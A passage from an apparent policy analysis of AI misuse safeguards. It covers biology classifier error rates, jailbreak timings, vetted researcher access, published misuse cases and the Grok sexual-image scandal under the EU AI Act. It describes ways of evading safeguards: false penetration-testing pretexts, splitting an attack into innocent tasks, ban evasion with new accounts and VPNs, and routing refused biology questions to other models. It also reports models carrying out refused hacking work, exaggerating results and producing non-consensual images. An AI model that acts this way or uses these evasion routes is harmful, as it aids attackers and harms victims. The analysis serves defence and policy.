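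These odds are tolerable if a flag only blocks an answer, because losing one answer is a small harm and stopping a weapons project is worth a lot of annoyance. They would not be if each flag led to a ban or a police report. Having people review every flag would also be expensive. Reviewing 50,000 flags a day at five minutes each would take about 520 people working eight-hour days.

Developers can get better odds by looking for accounts with repeated flags. These are good at distinguishing attackers from ordinary users but bad at distinguishing them from biologists, because false flags are concentrated among people who work on related subjects. If false flags were spread evenly, someone who had ten conversations a day would get one about every 200 days, so three in a week would be very suspicious. Suppose instead that 1% of all conversations concern biology or chemistry and that all the false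 flags fall on those. The false positive rate for these conversations would be 5%, and a biologist who had ten of them a day would be flagged about every other day.

### How long experts need to get through

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from several leading developers. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

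An expert needed about 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer forbidden questions about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The result is encouraging, but a single pair of systems is too little evidence to extrapolate a trend.

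Biology is also one of the best-defended areas. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the Institute, reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some recent systems fell to simple attacks that anyone could find. The Institute attributes these differences mostly to how much work each company has put into its defences. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break. In one public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

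Seven hours of an expert's time isn't much for a serious weapons programme. A novice, who the UK AI Security Institute expects would take far longer, faces a bigger obstacle unless someone shares a working attack. A developer that monitors accounts also has a chance to notice the attempt during those hours. Attackers' methods have improved since then too. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

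The Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Governments can use this "adaptation buffer" to strengthen other protections, such as the screening of DNA orders. It seems right to judge the filters by the delay they provide, though their value then depends partly on how governments use it.

### What the filters cost biologists

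The 0.05% figure applies to a fairly narrow filter on a model from 2025. Anthropic used a much broader filter for Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model that it released in June 2026. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards for all topics, including cybersecurity, took effect in less than 5% of sessions. The classifiers blocked almost every biology question and passed it to a weaker model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers, which was predictable because Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery.

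Anthropic defended this as the quickest way to make the model available to everyone else, since refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it introduced a rewritten constitution that described harmless uses in more detail, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

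Better rules can't fully solve the dual-use problem. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier whose only input is the text of a question about such work may have no information about who is asking or why.

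It is also hard to measure how much the filters hinder researchers. A blocked question that goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, which may often be good enough. But researchers who expect to be blocked may stop asking, and refusal rates don't include questions that were never asked.

### Access for vetted researchers

The usual approach is to check the user as well as the question. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that developers detect ambiguous questions and use verified information about the user to decide whether to answer.

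Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that content filters are fundamentally unsuited to biological design tools, because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein or sequence will do. They propose three tiers of checks modelled on anti-money-laundering rules for banks, with research institutions vouching for their scientists in the first tier. Their argument against filters is strongest for specialised tools that output sequences. A chatbot's written instructions are easier to judge, and the tests above show that filters can stop many of them.

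Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is only for organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and life scientists apply through its Life Sciences Verification Program. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, so monitoring continues after vetting.

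Published scores suggest that Fable's safeguards interfere little with science in general. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Fable's safeguards do intervene in protein design, where Anthropic gives only the Mythos score, 85.1%. The cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on the same test with its safeguards off. The verification programme also gives scientists access to Opus models with looser biology safeguards, so passing the checks may matter more to a protein designer than the choice between Mythos and Opus.

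OpenAI's filter also has two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the first looks only for the topic, such as biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted misuse. A topic filter can be simple because it doesn't have to judge intent, but it sends harmless requests such as biology homework to the second stage. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. It offers a less restricted service to selected institutions, but only if they already have service agreements with it, and after considering their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model.

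Google belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members use broadly the same methods. The Forum describes layers of refusal training and classifiers, different levels of access for different users, and tests of each safeguard separately and in combination. This description covers the membership in general, so it doesn't show how strict Google's biology filter is or how often it blocks researchers.

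Vetting could also make the public filter more accurate. If professional researchers caused four-fifths of the 50,000 false flags in the earlier example and all moved to a vetted service, about 10,000 false flags would remain, and about one flag in 106 would be a true case. Developers could then investigate flagged accounts more seriously, or keep the public filter strict with less harm to research.

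The Frontier Model Forum warns that identity checks raise privacy concerns, that attackers can pass them with stolen identities, and that they may exclude legitimate users who need to stay anonymous. Access programmes built around institutions are also likely to favour large universities and companies over independent researchers, small laboratories and scientists in poorer countries. A company that decides who may use the best research tools gains considerable power over science, and rejected applicants may have nowhere to appeal.

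A respectable employer doesn't guarantee good intentions either. The FBI concluded that a biodefence scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, and he would probably have passed most checks of this kind. Vetted services therefore still need some filters and monitoring, though they should block fewer borderline requests than services for unvetted users do.

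## Misuse of hosted models by determined users

Skilled, persistent users do get harmful help from hosted models. In the cases developers have published, these users mostly asked for work that looked legitimate, often giving a false reason for it, and some opened new accounts after a ban. A filter that checks one request at a time is bad at catching this. Developers have had more success examining everything an account does, but this takes longer and requires them to store their customers' conversations and sometimes read them.

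Almost all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. They choose which cases to publish and can't report misuse they never noticed, so the cases show how safeguards fail but not how often.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. It reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that the users had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

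The group's operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Such firms do attack their own clients' systems to find weaknesses, which made the story plausible. Each task looked harmless on its own, and the model lacked the context to connect them.

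Claude then searched the targets' networks, found and tested weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In its blog post about the campaign, Anthropic wrote that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per attack. The company first wrote there that the model had made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

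The model also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the operation. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations. By then some break-ins had succeeded, and closing Claude accounts couldn't remove intruders already inside those networks. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

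### What outside experts doubted

Experts quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* questioned how much the model had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all standard ones that defenders can already detect. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let others look for the same intruder. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited the company for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to intervene.

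Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, conceded to CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part and that people had done it. He still thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without the model. The figure of 80% to 90% therefore describes the work after the software existed, and the model's share would be smaller if the count included building it. Klein said that Anthropic shares the missing indicators privately with companies and research labs that have agreements with it.

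The attribution to China is also hard to check. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups, targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and working hours of nine to six with weekends off. He said he had further evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American service where detection was likely, and suggested the group wanted people to notice. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

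These doubts matter more for judging the threat than for judging the safeguards. Even if ten people with ordinary tools could have done everything Claude did, the model still did work that its developer had trained it to refuse. Anthropic detected the group from the volume and pattern of its requests, after checks on individual requests had failed to stop the work.

### Biological research in the September 2026 report

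Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biological research.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, sometimes for months, spread more easily and evade immunity. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and it is dual use. Judging by the application, the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier seemed to have blocked every related exchange.

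Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve access to AI models. The platform hid its users' locations and relied on a service that doesn't store conversations. It sent another company's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and warned other developers and government authorities.

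The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary subscriptions registered under new identities. Claude wrote much of the code that sent biology questions to more permissive models, because the operator presented the job as a way to reduce needless refusals. Claude also helped edit later write-ups of the chikungunya research, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. The editing was modest help, but it went to a project that the developer's own filter had rightly stopped.

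Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company could not tell whether the research had a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and acted out of caution. Klein told him, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, went well beyond the evidence Anthropic has published when he described the cases as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI.

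The other four cases show how uneven the protection was:

- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how the virus adapts to mammals. Because classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical.
- **Poxviruses.** Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade the immune system, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, so the classifier allowed it, though the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.
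- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxic molecules, largely for medical purposes. The filter hardly interfered, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using its service from unsupported regions, so it did not have to prove what they intended. It could not have used that reason to ban a scientist doing the same work in a country it serves.

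In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel was encouraged that Anthropic had detected and disrupted these attempts. The bird flu case supports him, since the filter greatly reduced what the researcher could gain. The chikungunya case supports him much less, because the operator quickly came back. Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except one attempt to copy a model's abilities. These models' stronger safeguards may partly explain this, but Fable 5 had been public for only about three months.

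### Similar cases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the operator asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI disabled the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the operator abilities unavailable from public sources.

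Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building surveillance tools, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the operator spread the work over smaller, later sessions. A group in northern Yemen used similar methods to get help with guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

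Google has also seen attackers use false pretexts. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reported that state-backed groups from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea misused the company's Gemini models in 2025, and warned of attackers posing as students in hacking competitions, where asking how to break into practice systems is legitimate. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described attackers as moving from early experiments to using AI on an industrial scale.

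### The argument from missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why better filters can't fully prevent misuse. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the link or attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

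Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. An attacker can leave out the context that would reveal the harm. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners, for example, work equally well against phishing emails written by people and by AI.

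The exceptions are outputs that are harmful however they are used. Narayanan and Kapoor give CSAM as an example and think developers should train models to refuse to produce it. They see biological weapons differently, because most of the questions an attacker would ask concern general biology. The toxin cases largely support their view. Anthropic concluded from such cases that, in highly technical dual-use fields, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

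In a fraud case from the same report, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented dating profiles. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while the studio advertised its service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that the deception wasn't visible in any single conversation.

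Asking users about their purpose wouldn't reliably supply the missing context, even if they answered honestly. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to its sweeping title and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that red teaming and refusal training have some use, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Refusals force an attacker to divide a project into innocent-looking parts. This takes time and some understanding of the project, and a novice may not know what the parts are.

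A developer can see much more than one request. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build safety into the model, because a reviewer can examine hundreds of requests from one account and take time to decide. Sometimes the reviewer can also compare the requests with an attack that has already happened.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose, as in the example about China's refusal mark, that each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

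P = 1 − 0.95^n

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after three blocked attempts, that chance falls to 14% with the same filter, because the attacker has only three chances to get a first success.

New accounts undo most of this gain. If the developer can't link them to the old ones, each gives the attacker three more chances.

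| Accounts used | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 17 | 93% |

Making it harder for banned attackers to return therefore helps a great deal. If an attacker managed to open another account after a ban only half the time, the overall chance of success would be 25%, no matter how long the attacker kept trying. If the attacker managed it 90% of the time, the chance would be 62%.

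The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. At the opposite extreme, 5% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have none, so trying again helps neither group. In practice, attackers also learn from failures, which raises their chances on later attempts.

It also assumes that one answer is enough. An attacker who needed ten such answers would use up more than 60 accounts on average. That would stop many individuals but not a well-funded organisation. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that were being used to copy Claude's abilities, an operation it attributes to Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

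The most important assumption is that the developer notices every failed attempt. Someone who asks only for innocent-looking parts of a project will trigger few blocks. If 95% of these requests got through, an average of 57 would succeed before the third block closed the account. A three-block rule would have done little to stop the espionage group.

Such a rule would also punish legitimate users. The biologist in the earlier example, whom a filter wrongly flags about every other day, would lose the account after about six days. Developers need to check what the blocked requests have in common before they close an account.

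### Following accounts, people and groups

Developers monitoring accounts can look for repeatedly blocked requests, unusually rapid requests, and individually harmless tasks that together make up an attack. Automated systems can search for these patterns and pass suspicious accounts to human investigators. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing ways to detect automated attacks earlier.

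An account doesn't always correspond to one person. The poxvirus application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests came from a legitimate customer's account. An attacker can also spread one project over many accounts, each of which looks unremarkable. When countering unauthorised copying of its models, Anthropic therefore tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, using metadata such as signs of shared infrastructure.

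Blocking whole countries has limited effect because users can disguise their location with VPNs. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), operators in China got around the company's regional block this way and produced social media posts, which attracted little attention. Identity checks are harder to get around. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. These checks make it harder to replace a banned account, but they don't stop an attacker who has stolen access from a verified customer.

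A user banned by one company may also move to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so no single developer could see the whole operation. Anthropic passed details to the other providers.

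Outside warnings can start an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, which the scammers used to contact victims. OpenAI banned the network, shared what it had learned, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return. Bans don't always keep users out, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after being banned.

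Companies have to decide how widely to share such warnings. Publishing technical traces would let more victims search for an intruder and let critics such as Beaumont check the findings, but attackers would also learn what to change. Sharing privately reduces that risk but excludes anyone without a sharing agreement.

### The cost to privacy

A developer can't review conversations it hasn't kept. The chikungunya platform exploited this by using a service with no data retention, and Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires some retention. But many honest customers have good reasons to want their conversations deleted. Lawyers and doctors handle other people's confidential information, and scientists may not want a company to hold their unpublished ideas.

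Investigators also have to look at a lot of innocent activity. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. When it investigates a reseller, it may see conversations from customers who have done nothing wrong and don't know Anthropic has their data. In some of the copying cases, Chinese developers had secretly sent their own users' conversations to Claude, including names, email addresses and company documents.

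Sharing makes the consequences more serious for people whom a company wrongly suspects. Anthropic did not publish the names of the biologists or their institutions because identifying them could expose them to harm. But it also says that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets that are useful for defence, and it hopes that such early insight will inform governments. A scientist might reasonably hesitate to discuss a sensitive vaccine project with a chatbot for that reason.

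In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects to companies making such choices for society without democratic oversight. Governments could at least limit how long companies keep conversations, when employees may read them, and what companies may pass to the authorities. Banned users should also be able to appeal, especially when the company admits it can't tell whether their work was harmful.

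Outsiders can't easily judge how much privacy this monitoring is worth giving up, because they don't know how well it works. Narayanan and Kapoor complained about this lack of information in 2024 and proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Companies have since published many more cases. To judge the trade-off, the public would also need to know how many accounts companies investigate, how many of those belong to innocent users, and how often banned users return.

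## Grok's sexual images and the EU ban on systems without safeguards

At the start of 2026, people misused the chatbot Grok by typing a short request under someone's photograph on the social network X. Grok then altered the picture and posted the result. This took none of the espionage group's skill or persistence, and ordinary filters would have stopped most of the requests. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make CSAM or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image generators that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring prompt moderation, but many of the Grok images that caused an outcry would fall outside the ban.

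### What Grok produced

Elon Musk's company xAI develops Grok and owned X at the time. In late December 2025, X gave users a quick way to edit photographs that other people had posted. Grok published the edited picture as a reply, often where the person in it would see it. Many users asked Grok to show women in bikinis or transparent clothes. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that Grok also produced images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes being physically harmed.

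The New York Times counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted over 11 days. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appear to show children.

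The figure for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error, because CCDH included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH also didn't examine the requests, so it couldn't tell how many images were edits of real photographs or whether anyone had consented. Vergnolle writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the sample doesn't support that claim, because 23,000 is a central estimate and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a serious failure for a mainstream product.

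### The restrictions and how well they worked

X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. Paying users are easier to identify, which may have deterred some people. But subscribers could still make the same requests, and free users could use the separate Grok app.

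On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for both subscribers and free users. It also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they were illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, a drop that could be due to chance. The reporters chose the requests, so these rates don't show how often Grok complied with typical users' requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, which is good evidence that refusing them was feasible. X's changes had reduced the images Grok posted publicly more than those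 users could obtain privately.

By autumn Grok was refusing at least some requests of this kind. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by the Guardian on simulated portraits. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI refused some requests to remove dresses but often removed women's hijabs, apparently treating this as a change of style. Such a picture may be a serious violation for a woman who wears a hijab, but a filter that detects only nudity won't block it.

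### What ordinary filtering would have prevented

Most of the requests needed no jailbreak because users said plainly what they wanted. A classifier that checked each request together with the photograph could have blocked these requests before Grok produced anything. A second classifier could have checked each finished picture for nudity or for someone who looked like a child, and the company could have withheld any flagged picture before Grok posted it on X.

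Because no filter can detect consent from a photograph, a developer can instead refuse every sexualising edit of an uploaded picture of a real person. This would frustrate some legitimate users, such as swimwear shops and adults editing pictures of themselves, but it would be far less harmful than blocking a biologist's research. X could also have let people edit only their own photographs, which would have removed the easiest way to harass a stranger.

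xAI had made filtering harder by offering a "spicy" setting for sexual content in its image generator. A company that allows some nudity can't simply block all of it, and has to separate invented adults from real people and children. That is more difficult, but the rule about uploaded photographs would still have dealt with most of the problem on X.

False positives were also much less of an obstacle than they are for weapons filters. Suppose a filter had caught 95% of the sexualised images in CCDH's estimate and wrongly blocked 1% of the other images. It would have stopped about 2.85 million sexualised images and 16,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its flags would have been correct. If a filter with the same error rates had targeted only images of children, about a third of its flags would have been correct, compared with one in 500 in the earlier weapons example.

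The same filter would have missed about 1,200 of the 23,000 images of children. Users would also have found ways around it, for instance by using euphemisms or undressing someone through a series of small edits. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude or sexual pictures of a person, but Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that people can get around these blocks too. She links to an October 2026 Ars Technica report in which researchers found the companies' new models easy to trick. Getting around these blocks at least takes the user some effort.

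Staffing probably explains part of the difference. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while an outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of the year. She concludes that the company removed safeguards or never built them, to gain speed, edginess and market value. That motive is harder to prove than the lack of safeguards, but a team that small could hardly have tested an image editor properly before release.

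### Investigations and lawsuits

The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

X had not assessed Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had submitted. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a low risk. X's reports on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages and limiting children's access to the platform. Those measures would do little for a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone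 else has posted there.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations in January, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. According to a March report in Le Monde that Vergnolle cites, the prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

Plaintiffs have sued in the United States. Vergnolle mentions accusations, reported in September 2026, that the company trained Grok on CSAM, and a claim in an amended complaint that it left out "industry-standard guardrails". These remain allegations. If the second case reaches a full hearing, the court may have to decide which safeguards were standard in the industry, which now matters under EU law as well.

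### The 2026 amendment

MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026) reported on 15 January that 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, wanted the Commission to ban AI nudity apps. Negotiators added a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act that they were already discussing, and reached a provisional deal on 7 May. One of them, Michael McNamara, told Euronews (2026) that people had seen a gap in the law on deepfakes, which the EU had until then treated mainly as a matter of privacy and transparency. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that members approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

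The amendment adds two prohibitions to Article 5, the Act's list of banned practices. Both cover putting an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. Jarovsky (2026) sets out the text in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

| | Article 5(1)(ba): intimate material | Article 5(1)(bb): CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears | An identifiable real person | A child, who may be wholly synthetic |
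| Does consent matter? | Yes, explicit consent makes it lawful | No |
| What it must show | Intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, realistically | Material that meets the definition in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse |
| Exception | Edits that don't increase exposure or change the sexual activity | Cases in which national law recognises a "without right" defence, such as police work |

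The reasons for the amendment are in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal none of these and show no sexual activity.

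So Grok could show a woman in an ordinary bikini against her will without breaching the new ban. X's own rule of 14 January was stricter because it covered revealing clothes in general. A picture of a child in a bikini isn't automatically CSAM under the 2011 directive either, though a sexual pose or a focus on the child's genitals could make it CSAM. The ban would have covered the worst of Grok's output but perhaps only a minority of the 3 million images in CCDH's estimate. Privacy law, criminal law and the DSA may cover some of the rest.

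The definition is narrow because a law against all revealing edits would also cover clothes shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. But the law could have exempted shops and still covered someone who edits a stranger's photo to humiliate her by showing her in her underwear.

### When a general-purpose system is banned

Article 5(1a) limits both prohibitions to two situations. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. In the second, which matters for chatbots and general image generators, the provider did not intend this, but the system makes the material easily and lacks proper safeguards.

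The second condition applies only to output that is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible". After Grok, no provider of a photo editor can plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen users undressing people in photographs. Reproducibility excludes one-off results that nobody can obtain again. Under the article, authorities are to consider the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions, so they can take the whole product into account. For example, an edit button under other people's photographs makes misuse more likely, even if the underlying model is no worse than a competitor's.

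The law sets no threshold for how often a request for a forbidden image must succeed before the ban applies. If such a request succeeded once in 1,000 attempts, a tester might never reproduce the result, but a service that received a million of them would produce about 1,000 forbidden images. It would make sense to judge a large service by the number of forbidden images it produces, since a low success rate doesn't reduce the harm to each victim.

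The output must also be possible without "significant technical modification" of the system. Rewording or repeating a request does not modify the system, so ordinary jailbreaks count against the provider. Retraining the model on a collection of nude photographs would probably count as significant modification. Cases in between, such as installing a small add-on made by someone else, are most common with open-weight models.

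Even a system that meets all of these conditions is legal if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the forbidden output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report. A service could therefore comply on the day of its release and fall under the ban months later because its provider ignored complaints. xAI would have had particular trouble with the requirement to correct misuse, because Grok posted its pictures in public and the press widely reported complaints about them within days.

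### What may count as "reasonable and adequate"

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards:

- cleaning the training data
- refusal training
- safe prompt design and controls on output
- filters on requests while the system runs
- classifiers that check content
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- a procedure for reporting content and acting on reports

These are nearly all the layers that a request for help making a nerve agent would have to pass. None is compulsory, but the provider of a hosted image generator would struggle to comply with the ban without filtering requests or outputs.

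A safeguard is reasonable if it suits the particular system. For a company that controls its system through a website or platform, reasonable safeguards can include tracking misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Under the recital, what is reasonable also depends on how the provider releases the system, for example as open source.

An adequate safeguard must match the state of the art and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. The first requirement stops a company from doing less than its competitors. Under the second, even if researchers can easily trick every leading image generator, a provider can't defend an ineffective filter just by pointing out that its competitors' filters also fail.

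"Demonstrably" may turn out to be the most important word in the recital, because a provider that has never attacked its own system cannot convincingly show that its filter works. The ban therefore gives providers a strong reason to red-team even small image generators that Article 55 does not cover.

The article requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital also accepts a sufficient reduction. The recital's standard is more realistic, because no filter stops everything and a literal reading of the article would outlaw nearly every image generator. But if a conflict reached a court, the article would prevail. A filter that stops 95% of attempts would hardly meet the article's standard unless the provider also suspended users who kept trying.

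On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the bans apply, and it will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before the guidelines are final. Like the Commission's other guidelines on prohibited practices, these won't bind the courts, but authorities are likely to follow them. They would be most useful if they specified what evidence of testing a provider should keep, how many attempts a test should allow, and how quickly a provider must fix a reported weakness.

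### Three invented products

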